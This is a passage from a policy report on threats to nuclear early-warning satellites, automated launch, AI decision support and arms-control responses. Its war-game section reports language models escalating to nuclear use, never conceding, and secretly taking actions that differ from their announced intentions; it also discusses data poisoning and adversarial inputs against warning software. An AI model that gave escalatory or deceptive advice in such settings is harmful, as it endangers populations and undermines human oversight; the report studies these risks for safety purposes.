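Korobushin's interview suggests why the loss was tolerable. Soviet satellites detected an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not treat it as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles were ready to fire in 60 seconds. By those figures, a force that had lost its satellites would still have nearly 13 minutes for a human to decide whether to launch. Korobushin had been in charge of the control systems and may have overstated their performance, and the figures do not apply to missiles launched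 from a nearby submarine.

Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 article cites an interview in which Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said that Perimeter was working and had been improved. The article does not say when Russia improved it or whether the lost satellites were the reason. Russia could also have changed its alert levels or launch instructions without outsiders noticing. Perimeter may already have made further automation unnecessary. If so, Russia's restraint is weaker evidence of what states without such a system would do.

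Russia's satellites failed from age in peacetime, and Russia knew that nobody had attacked them. A government that lost its satellites overnight during a war would have no time to build new ones, and would have to consider that missiles might follow. The Russian case is good evidence that doubt alone does not lead to automated launch, but weak evidence of how a government would respond to suddenly losing its satellites in a crisis.

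### When would the risk be worth taking?

The fourth premise, that the benefit outweighs the risk of a mistaken launch, can be written as an inequality. Suppose a government in a crisis is considering whether to switch on an automatic system. Let *a* be the chance of a real attack during the crisis, *m* the amount by which the machine reduces the chance that retaliation fails, and *L* the cost of failing to retaliate. Let *q* be the extra chance of a launch by mistake if there is no attack, and *F* the cost of such a launch. Switching the system on makes sense only if

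*a* × *m* × *L* > (1 − *a*) × *q* × *F*

The left side is the expected loss from failed retaliation that the machine would prevent, and the right side is the expected loss from the false launches it would add. The table uses invented figures.

| Situation | *a* | *m* | *q* | Left side | Right side | Switch on if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites working | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 *L* | 0.0001 *F* | *L* is more than half of *F* |
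| Satellites blinded, machine easily fooled | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 0.005 *L* | 0.005 *F* | *L* is at least about equal to *F* |
| Satellites blinded, machine hard to fool | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.005 *L* | 0.0005 *F* | *L* is more than a tenth of *F* |

Interference raises the left side because blinding suggests that an attack may be coming and because people with poor data are more likely to respond too late. It also raises the right side, because the machine has poor data too. In the example, the left side becomes 25 times larger. The right side becomes five times larger if the machine copes well with damaged data and 50 times larger if it doesn't. Interference therefore strengthens the case for automation only if the machine copes well, which is doubtful. A government that overestimated its machine would underestimate the increase on the right side.

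For most governments, *F* should be much larger than *L*, so the machine would have to be extremely reliable to be worth switching on. A false launch would provoke retaliation from an undamaged enemy and destroy the country that the weapons were supposed to protect. If retaliation fails after a real attack, much of that destruction has already happened, and firing back would not undo it. Most of *L* is the loss of deterrence, since an enemy that expects no retaliation is more likely to attack. An automatic system can reduce that loss only if the enemy knows about it.

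Perimeter could reverse this result if it served its stated purpose and led leaders to wait when they would otherwise have launched on a doubtful warning. It might then prevent more false launches than it caused. In that case *q* would be negative, and the inequality would hold however large *F* was. There is no good public evidence on whether Soviet leaders would have waited.

### Which states have most reason to automate?

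Horowitz and colleagues argue that the less secure a country's nuclear forces are, the more willing it will be to accept risky automation. Such a country has a large *m* in the inequality. The United States can fall back on its submarines, so a machine that launched its silo missiles a few minutes sooner would add little. Russia also has submarines, as well as mobile missiles and Perimeter, but it worries more than the United States about a surprise attack.

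Giving generals the authority to launch in advance is a cheaper protection against decapitation than building an automated launch system, but it is unattractive to a ruler who fears a coup. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that such a ruler might automate nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground to their rivals.

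North Korea fits all of these descriptions. Its arsenal is small, its enemies have openly discussed killing its leaders, and one family holds most of the power. A law it adopted in 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. This could refer to a machine or equally to standing orders to officers, which would be pre-delegation. North Korea has no known early-warning satellites, so the loss of satellite warning could not push it to automate. Cutting its communications would be more dangerous, because its commanders might conclude that the attack described in the law had begun.

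China is the most important case for satellite interference, because its forces are less secure than American or Russian ones and it is starting to rely on warning satellites. According to research that Horowitz and colleagues cite, Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, while American officials have the opposite priority. The Chinese priority gives more weight to *L* in the inequality. So far China has responded by investing in AI to detect attacks and advise commanders, and it has informally agreed with the United States to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Its tradition of tight political control could encourage automation if leaders would not trust a general with the decision, but they might not trust a machine with it either.

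## Would AI judge damaged warning data better than people do?

China's approach, using AI to detect attacks and advise commanders, is easier for other states to copy than automated launch. AI used this way never gives an order, but it can shape what leaders see before they give one. The risk depends on the AI's task and on how it performs when someone is jamming or blinding its sensors.

| Task | Status in the United States | Effect of interference |
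|---|---|---|
| Spot launches in sensor data | Rule-based software in use; learning software in development | Inputs differ from anything in the training data |
| Combine sensors | Rule-based software in use; the Pentagon is seeking an AI version | Each remaining sensor counts for more |
| Fill gaps left by lost sensors | Partly sought, in the same project | Estimates may pass for evidence |
| Advise on options | A stated aim, with few public details | Advice inherits errors from the earlier tasks |
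| Decide to launch | Only proposed, by outside writers | Nobody catches those errors |

### What Strategic Command uses and wants

Computers have long sorted American warning data, mostly by following rules that programmers wrote. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 discussion among 30 officials, academics and other specialists about what AI might add. The United States already used rule-based "classic AI" to combine data from several command centres for tactical warning. It was probably also exploring machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples. Participants could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Much of the network was too old to run modern AI, and participants knew of no official guidance for deciding which uses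 to allow.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. The software is meant to reduce the number of false tracks.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, has asked companies for a more ambitious system. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the request as a search for AI that can cut through the confusion of missile defence. DIU's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for software that combines radar, satellite images, video and classified reports and shows the result within five seconds. The software should still tell closely spaced objects apart when the data are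 degraded, and attach a confidence score and a record of sources to its findings. Its alerts should be able to support a human analyst or feed "automated workflows".

That request covers space and missile threats in general, not nuclear retaliation. But the same satellites serve missile defence and nuclear warning, so a tool built for missile defence could end up informing nuclear warning. The Pentagon also intends to connect the two more closely. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking the sensors and commanders of all the armed services relies on AI to interpret incoming data. Integrating NC3 is one of the strategy's five lines of effort.

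Strategic Command's leaders have praised AI in general terms. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said AI would provide "decision advantage", but stressed the need for "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). Cotton's successor, Admiral Correll, has gone further, saying in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". Correll also wants to preserve human judgement. These statements imply that a person would still order a launch, but they don't specify how much of the work before that order a machine would do.

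### More time and fewer false alarms

AI could help most when interference has left leaders with little time. Software that cut the assessment of an intercontinental attack from four minutes to one would increase the president's decision time from 18 minutes to 21 with working satellites, and from four to seven with radar alone. It could not recover the 14 minutes lost without the satellites, because a radar cannot detect missiles that are still below its horizon.

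Leaders might not get to use the extra minutes. Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and speed up the conflict. Whether AI gives people more time to think therefore depends as much on procedure as on computing speed.

A second benefit would be fewer false alarms. Crews at Buckley see six to twenty missiles even on a quiet shift, which adds up to thousands of real launches a year to train a model on. Agahi suggests AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also check the readings for odd patterns that point to a faulty sensor.

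The false alarm of June 1980 came from a faulty chip in a communications computer, so checking the sensors would not have caught it. An AI program that compared the sensor reports with the screens at Strategic Air Command could have caught the error in seconds, but so could a few lines of ordinary code. The workshop's organisers recommend asking, before each use of AI, whether something simpler would work.

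### What interference does to a learning system

Software can learn what a launch looks like from thousands of real examples, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack for it to learn from. Engineers have to use simulations, which reflect their own guesses about how an enemy would attack. Human crews have the same handicap, since they learn from exercises. However, a person may notice that events do not resemble any exercise and say so, while machine-learning software often assigns high confidence to its answer even when the input is unlike anything in its training data.

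Testing cannot easily show how reliable such a system is. If a system gives false alarms at an average rate *r*, the chance that it gives none in a period *t* is e^(−*rt*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rt* is about 3. A year of testing without a false alarm therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about three a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate under jamming is below one per decade, engineers would need about 30 years of jammed data without a false alarm. They could simulate 30 years in far less time, but the simulation would include only the kinds of jamming they had thought of.

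Training software on deliberately damaged data helps it handle the kinds of damage included in the training. For example, a dazzled satellite loses part of its image, and engineers can prepare the software for that by blanking out parts of old images. Confidence scores are less useful than they seem, because a program that is right 99 per cent of the time when it reports 99 per cent confidence on familiar data may be wrong more often at that confidence level when the data are jammed.

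An adversary can also design inputs to mislead the machine. Researchers have repeatedly made image-recognition software mislabel a picture by changing it in ways a person would barely notice. Doing this to a warning satellite would be much harder, because an attacker outside the network cannot edit the image and would have to create sources of heat or light in the satellite's view. The attacker also could not test the trick on secret software without revealing the trick. Data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a system learns from, might be easier, and the workshop's participants thought the risk was still high. People can be fooled too, but every copy of a program will make the same mistake, whereas two crews may disagree about a strange signal.

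The loss of one sensor makes an error in another more dangerous. In the earlier probability example, a radar alarm with blinded satellites implied an 83 per cent chance of attack, but that figure depended on a guess about how strongly blinding points to an attack. A program that combined the evidence would need the same guess and might report 83 per cent without disclosing it, whereas an officer could tell the president that the figure depended on a guess.

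Software that fills gaps in the data could do even more harm. Suppose the satellites are out of action for an innocent reason, so that a radar alarm implies a 9 per cent chance of attack. A program then uses the radar data to estimate what the satellites would have detected. If the system counts this estimate as a satellite report, it will raise the chance to 99 per cent without any new information. On a screen, the attack might appear to satisfy dual phenomenology, with two kinds of sensor in agreement.

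### When the human sees only the machine's summary

A human in the loop is meant to catch such errors, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over other evidence, makes that less likely. The workshop's participants cited extensive research in which people followed a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. They also worried that crews who rely on machines would lose the skills they need when the machines fail. Some thought AI might instead correct human biases by presenting facts in a more balanced way.

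A person's approval is useful only if the person is more likely to approve a true alarm than a false one. Suppose officers confirm 95 per cent of true alarms. If they can look at the raw data and call the radar crews, they might confirm only 10 per cent of false ones, so each confirmation multiplies the odds of a real attack by 9.5. If they see only a summary that reads "attack, high confidence" for true and false alarms alike, they will confirm 95 per cent of the false ones too, and their confirmation leaves the odds unchanged.

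To be an effective check on the machine, the officer needs some evidence that it has not already used or summarised. In 1983, Petrov could consider the small number of missiles reported and his own doubts about a new system. The officer also needs time to use the evidence and permission to disagree. The Defense Innovation Unit's demand for a record of sources would help if there were time to read the record, because it could show that a "satellite report" was really an estimate.

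In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets, which made targeting much faster. Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. Bad intelligence can mislead people with or without AI, but a faster process gives them less time to find the mistake. A president deciding whether to retaliate would have only minutes to find it, and could not correct it after a launch.

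### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The AI most likely to advise on options is the language model, the technology behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of these models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

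At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The table gives each model's record over 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

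Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes simulated an accident by replacing a nuclear-level move with a more violent one. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. This result should be the most concerning to anyone planning to use such a model for advice after interference has shortened the time to decide. But the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, after which the losing side was defeated, rather than the time to think.

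The games show very little about warning systems. The models received no sensor data, and after each turn they learned exactly what the other side had done. The accident rule came closest to a false alarm, because the opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack, but the attack was real. The rules also rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more forceful action gained territory. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and companies have since replaced the models. No humans played the same games for comparison.

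There is no full replication yet, but a larger study found that models were more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, asking each question five times and collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, although the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

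The two results conflict less than they seem to. Payne counted games in which nuclear use occurred, and each game contained about 31 choices. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use each time, 47 per cent of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap may come from Payne's scoring rules or from the pressure of a continuing crisis, which single questions do not reproduce.

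The models' inconsistency may matter more for advice than their average aggression. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and a non-nuclear course on others. Recommendations can also vary with language. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models received the same history of a fictional crisis in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A staff officer who asked only once, in one language, would not see this variation.

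Consistency would not make a model safe, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of them. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either. They cite an earlier US-China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts, though it had no nuclear options. These results are some evidence against using these models as advisers, but they do not show whether different software could recognise a missile in a damaged image.

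### Tasks that leave the choice with people

No public test has compared AI with trained crews on jammed or incomplete warning data, so the claim that AI would judge such data better is unproven. AI can be useful without being the better judge, provided that people can check its work in time and still have everything they would have had without it. Similarly, the workshop's participants were less worried about results that people could check without time pressure than about results meant to support a rapid decision.

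Monitoring the sensors fits that condition best. AI could help crews distinguish an accidental failure from an attack by detecting satellite jamming, identifying the affected readings and checking whether the fault resembled ordinary breakdowns from past years. If the AI could not identify the cause, it would have to report that, because wrongly reporting an attack would push leaders towards retaliation.

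AI could also sort possible launches, as long as it marked doubtful ones instead of deleting them, because a deleted track could be a real attack that no one got to review. When combining sensor data, it should keep each sensor's report separate and label estimates as estimates. It should never count an estimate as the second confirmation that dual phenomenology requires, even when satellites have failed.

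AI advice on options is safer before a crisis than during one. Planners with months to prepare can ask a model the same question many times, find its inconsistencies and discard bad suggestions. They can also use AI to build exercises in which crews practise with jammed data. With minutes left, a machine that reduced the president's options to a short list would be making part of the decision, especially if the list left out waiting. A single confidence score could also hide a reason to wait, such as the fact that the satellites were blind and only one kind of sensor had reported an attack.

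## Which technical changes and agreements could lower the danger?

Some measures would keep warning systems working despite enemy interference. Others would reduce the pressure to act quickly when warning is lost, protect the satellites by agreement, or keep machines from ordering a launch. Governments can buy better hardware without a rival's consent, and the United States is spending heavily on it.

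### Hundreds of satellites in low orbit

The Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the US Space Force, is buying a network of at least 300 to 500 small satellites, some to track missiles and others to relay the data. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the cost at nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029. The network is meant to prevent the first step in the chain, in which interference degrades warning, because it can lose a few of its hundreds of satellites and still work.

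Many satellites are needed in low orbit anyway, because each one sees little of the Earth. A satellite at height *h* sees at most the part of the Earth within an angle λ of the point below it, where cos λ = *R*/(*R* + *h*) and *R* is the Earth's radius. At 1,000 kilometres, λ is about 30 degrees and the satellite sees 7 per cent of the surface, compared with 42 per cent from geostationary orbit.

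SDA's first operational batch will have 28 tracking satellites. On average, about 1.9 of them will be able to see any one place, just under the two needed to view a missile from different angles and plot its path in three dimensions. GAO lists 54 more in the second batch and 72 in the third. In July 2026 the Space Force ordered another 36 for up to $1.75 billion, bringing the total to 190 (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*).

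To hide one missile field for half an hour, an attacker would have to disable every satellite that could see it during that time, roughly 40 of the 190 by a rough calculation. To hide the same field from the geostationary fleet, the attacker might need to disable only one or two.

Most of this protection is still years away. As of July 2026, none of the four launches of the first batch's tracking satellites had taken place, according to DefenseScoop's *SDA resumes satellite launch campaign following months-long pause, tech issues* (2026). An unofficial launch calendar, *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A*, lists one of them for the first half of 2027. SDA had paused launches for nine months because of faults in its first 42 relay satellites. Some had engine trouble and could not reach the right orbit, and the manufacturer lost contact with one. The agency's director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, said the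 network could absorb such losses because "we expect to take hits and be able to continue the mission." GAO reports that the network will reach full capability only with the third batch, which should start launching in 2029.

The satellites also last only about five years. The two most recent orders each averaged roughly $49 million per satellite, so replacing a fifth of 190 satellites every year would cost nearly $1.9 billion, not counting the launches, the ground systems and the relay satellites. GAO found that the Pentagon has no reliable estimate of the full cost.

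GAO's other criticisms bear more directly on interference. A satellite in low orbit moves quickly over the ground, which makes it harder to separate a missile from the background, and the auditors found that SDA had overrated the readiness of its technology. In 2023 one contractor, Raytheon, agreed to build seven tracking satellites, then asked to withdraw before the year ended. It had underestimated the software needed for unexpected events, such as a satellite having to work without the ground after losing its network connection, which jamming could cause.

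A larger network may also encourage the threat it is meant to withstand. The July order was for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defence project, and Raju and Wan argue that American missile defence has driven China and Russia to develop counterspace weapons. They mention a five-to-ten-year moratorium on space-based missile defences as one way to ease this pressure. The tracking satellites carry no weapons, but they would help interceptors find their targets, so Russia and China have a reason to disable them.

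### One nuclear explosion against many satellites

The weapon that Russia is reportedly developing would threaten a large low constellation much more than a few interceptors would.

| Attack | A few hardened satellites in high orbit | Hundreds of unhardened satellites in low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor from the ground | Takes hours to arrive, but each loss is serious | Takes minutes to arrive, but the attacker needs dozens |
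| Weapon waiting in orbit | Can stay close to its target for months | Can easily reach only satellites in similar orbits |
| Laser on the ground | Dazzling is possible, damage unlikely | Damage is easier, but only to satellites passing over |
| Nuclear explosion in low orbit | Most would probably keep working | Most could fail within weeks or months |
| Intrusion into the ground network | Could affect the whole fleet | Could affect the whole fleet |

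Hardening means building a satellite to survive nuclear effects, for instance with shielding and electronics that tolerate more radiation. If a satellite can absorb five years' worth of normal radiation and an explosion raises the rate fiftyfold, it would reach its limit in about five weeks. A satellite able to absorb ten times as much would last a year, long enough to launch some replacements. Neither would survive a nearby explosion.

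Because of this delay, an explosion 1,000 kilometres up would be a poor way to hide an immediate attack from a large constellation. It would have a direct line to about a quarter of the satellites at that height, and many of those would be thousands of kilometres away. Much of the network might still be working half an hour later, when missiles launched at the same moment would arrive. The victim would know that its low-orbit warning was going to fail over the coming weeks, and would have that long to switch to radars and high satellites, if it still had any.

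The United States has hardened warning satellites for now. Albon (2024), in *Space Force mulling nuclear protection for missile-tracking satellites*, reported that the present geostationary satellites are hardened and that their Next-Gen OPIR replacements will be too. Colonel Rob Davis, who oversaw sensor purchases, acknowledged that the Space Force had put less effort into hardening the new satellites in low and medium orbits, partly because of the cost and the urgency of tracking fast missiles. The service had started a study of nuclear protection that could change later batches. It also planned to eventually retire the older kind of satellite and rely entirely on the new network.

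That last step would give up much of the benefit, because high and low satellites are vulnerable to different attacks and an enemy would need several weapons to defeat both. In an article for the Atlantic Council, Peter L. Hays and Sarah Mineiro advise against trusting low satellites with nuclear missions unless the Pentagon can make them resilient to nuclear attack at an acceptable cost. Their condition is sensible, and until low satellites meet it, the United States has good reason to keep a few hardened satellites in high orbit despite their cost.

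### Spare ground stations and separate satellites

Extra satellites help little if an attacker can cut their links to the ground. SDA's design lets satellites pass data to one another by laser, so one that cannot reach a ground station can send its report through other satellites to a different station. Laser beams are also much narrower than radio beams, which makes them harder to intercept or jam. During its first launches, the agency had trouble connecting satellites to the ground and concluded that it would need more ground entry points.

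More antennas protect against jamming or bombing at one site. They give less protection against an intruder, because the plan has only two operations centres, and a shared software flaw could affect both. The network also does some of the analysis in space. A computer on each satellite converts the sensor's images into a track of the missile's position, motion and brightness, which is then sent down. This saves time and bandwidth. But during the Soviet false alarm of 1983, staff looked for a missile in the satellite's images, which they could not have done with only a track. Letting crews call up the original images when a report looked doubtful would restore that check, though it would take some extra time.

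Using separate satellites for nuclear and conventional tasks addresses a different risk, that the victim of a conventional attack will think a nuclear strike is coming. The United States has started separating its nuclear and conventional communications satellites. Wilson and Rumbaugh (2023), in *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space*, trace the change to Air Force decisions between 2017 and 2019, and conclude that purchasing reforms and bureaucratic politics drove it more than any strategy for avoiding nuclear war.

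Specialists disagree about whether separating nuclear from conventional satellites helps. An enemy that wanted to avoid nuclear escalation could attack the conventional satellites and spare the nuclear ones. But having that option might also make it more willing to attack satellites. It might also be unable to tell the two kinds apart, or might not believe what it was told about them.

Separation could also make any remaining attack a stronger sign of a nuclear strike. In the invented figures used earlier for a conventional war with Russia, Russia would attack dual-use warning satellites in 30 per cent of purely conventional wars, and an attack implied only a 6 per cent chance of a nuclear strike. If separation removed most of the conventional motive and cut the 30 per cent to 1 per cent, attacks on the nuclear satellites would become about eleven times rarer, but each would imply a 65 per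 cent chance of a nuclear strike. Separation is therefore worth having if it prevents nearly all such attacks, but it would make an accident or a misjudged attack more dangerous.

Wilson and Rumbaugh deal only with communications. For missile warning, separation would mean buying two sets of infrared sensors to watch the same launches, and the United States is instead combining missions. GAO describes the low-orbit network as serving both missile warning and missile tracking, and the first batch of satellites will include some designed for missile defence.

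### Relying less on a quick launch

A government prepared to ride out an attack loses much less when its satellites fail, and has less reason to want a machine that decides faster. This holds whether the cause is a laser, an intruder or a broken part. If Blair was right about how fragile the American command network is, strengthening that network may matter more than adding survivable weapons.

Supporters of launch on warning object that it helps to deter an attack. If an enemy knew that the missiles would stay in their silos, it could plan to destroy them all. This objection is weaker for the United States, which has about 400 Minuteman missiles, normally with one warhead each. An attacker that aimed two warheads at every silo would use 800 to destroy 400, and would still face hundreds more at sea. The objection is stronger for China, which has built many new silos and has a shorter record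 of submarine patrols. China could not strengthen its submarine force quickly, because building submarines and developing experienced crews takes many years.

The United States could also keep the option to launch on warning while planning as if it would never use it. The rule that both satellites and radars must first detect the attack already partly does this. Stressing that rule publicly might reassure Russia and China that a satellite failure would not lead to a hasty American launch, but it would also reveal to them that blinding the satellites would keep the Minuteman force in its silos. A president could adopt the practice without announcing it, which would still reduce the risk of an American mistake but would not reassure other countries.

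### What treaties say about interference

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement that most directly addresses this problem. It aims to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war and has no expiry date. Article 3 requires each country to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war.

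The article requires the United States and Russia to report interference to each other but does not forbid it, and China is not a party. Reporting addresses the risk of misreading, since a Russian government that had not caused a failure could say so before Washington drew its own conclusion. However, the victim would have to tell its main rival that its warning system was impaired, perhaps when it most feared an attack.

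The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but it sets no automatic penalty for violations and does not forbid building such a weapon and keeping it on the ground. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. The treaty also requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests in space. Raju and Wan note a Philippine proposal to explore that phrase, which they think could lead to a procedure for consulting about security problems. Such a procedure would be a modest gain, but it would include China.

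The rule against interfering with satellites that check treaty compliance lapsed with New START. It did not explicitly mention warning satellites. Wilson and Rumbaugh cite work by the historian Aaron Bateman showing that the United States and the Soviet Union had not defined "interference" during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow could revive the rule without agreeing on numbers of warheads. A useful version would explicitly cover warning satellites and specify whether dazzling a satellite for an hour counts as interference.

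Raju and Wan go further and propose that China, Russia and the United States commit not to attack or disrupt any nuclear command system. The United States has indicated at the UN that it could be open to rules for particular space systems, especially those with a direct role in nuclear deterrence. Russia and China have a reason to hesitate, because American warning satellites also help to shoot down conventional missiles, and a promise to leave them alone would protect an American advantage in a conventional war. They might want something in return, such as limits on missile defence, but the United States has refused to accept a general ban that would cover missile defence.

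Pledges not to carry out destructive anti-satellite tests have won wider support. The United States made one in April 2022, and that December the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9. China and Russia voted against it, and China complained that the text did not cover the development, deployment or use of the weapons. That criticism is fair, and the pledge also leaves out jamming, lasers, hacking and weapons already in orbit. It would mainly limit debris in low orbit, where the new tracking satellites will fly. It would do little for the geostationary warning satellites, which no interceptor test has hit.

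### Keeping other spacecraft 700 kilometres away

James Acton and Thomas MacDonald proposed "keep-out zones" in *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (Defense One, December 2021). The United States, Russia and China would agree not to manoeuvre their spacecraft within 430 miles (about 700 kilometres) of one another's high-altitude satellites. A country that needed to pass through a zone to reposition a satellite would give at least 24 hours' notice.

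The zones would mainly give a satellite's owner more time to ask questions or move the satellite. At ten metres a second, a craft would need about 19 hours to cover 700 kilometres, compared with eight minutes to cover five kilometres. At 100 metres a second, it would still need about two hours to cover the longer distance. An unannounced approach would also be better evidence of hostile intent than it is today, when close visits are common. Acton and MacDonald accept that the zones could not stop a determined attacker, and they urge negotiation in peacetime because it would be next to impossible during a war.

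Crowding is a practical obstacle. The geostationary belt is about 265,000 kilometres around, so it would have room for about 380 satellites if each had to stay 700 kilometres from its neighbours, and more than 500 already work there. The proposal would need less space because it restricts only manoeuvres by three countries near one another's satellites, but satellites already close together would still need exceptions. All three countries would also have to give up close inspection and eavesdropping, which they evidently value. Raju and Wan report another objection, that a zone could amount to claiming part of space as national territory. They favour a simpler commitment to avoid approaches without the other side's consent, with agreed steps for exchanging information when an approach happens. That would be easier to negotiate, but without a fixed distance the parties would have to argue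 over what counts as an approach.

### Promises to keep a human in control

The last step in the chain is handing the launch decision to a machine. Several governments have promised to prevent this, though their wording and level of commitment differ.

| Promise | Form | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision |
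| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Joint paper for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Affirmation at a meeting in Lima | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | Statement of policy in law | Carrying out a presidential decision |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Officials' accounts of talks | Accounts differ |

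The 2022 promises are broader than the one in Lima because the word "informing" covers the assessment of an attack, where a machine is most likely to gain influence first. The American wording also stayed in use after the administration that wrote it left office. Hays quotes General Cotton of Strategic Command repeating it to the Senate in March 2025. But none of the promises specifies how much a person must see or do to count as in control.

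The Lima wording leaves a larger gap because it does not specify when a human must make the decision. A government that adopted Lowther and McGiffin's proposal could argue that a human had made the decision months before the attack. The 2022 wording is harder to evade because it also covers the actions that carry out the decision.

Section 1638 is law, so a president cannot simply drop it. According to the section, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions. That seems to count against Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. But "should not" in a statement of policy is weaker than a ban on funding such a system, which Congress could also pass.

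The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and most of the nuclear-armed states did not vote for this one. Russia has made none of the promises in the table.

The United States and China have held talks on AI but have put little in writing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the autumn talks of 2026, called the Lima affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached. Earlier talks, which opened in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of American president. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a research centre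 at Tsinghua University. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for a first round before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. Axios reported that the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after that summit.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks,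 so the Lima affirmation remains the clearest shared commitment on nuclear weapons.

The incident channel could be more useful than another general promise. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested an AI hotline and talks on handling AI errors that might lead to escalation. If the two governments extended the new channel to unexplained failures of warning satellites, they would have something like the third article of the 1971 agreement. The channel would help only if someone in Beijing answered within minutes and Washington believed the answer.

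### What could anyone verify?

Rules about visible events are the easiest to check, and rules about software the hardest.

| Rule | What outsiders could observe | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No destructive tests | The launch and the debris | Whether a missile defence test was also practice against satellites |
| No close approaches | The path of each spacecraft | The purpose of an approach that the owner had announced |
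| No interference with warning satellites | Jamming or dazzling, by the victim | Sometimes who did it, and whether hidden code was waiting in the network |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit | The satellite's orbit, and its outside from close up | What was inside |
| A human orders any launch | Crews, command posts and exercises | Whether software could act without them |

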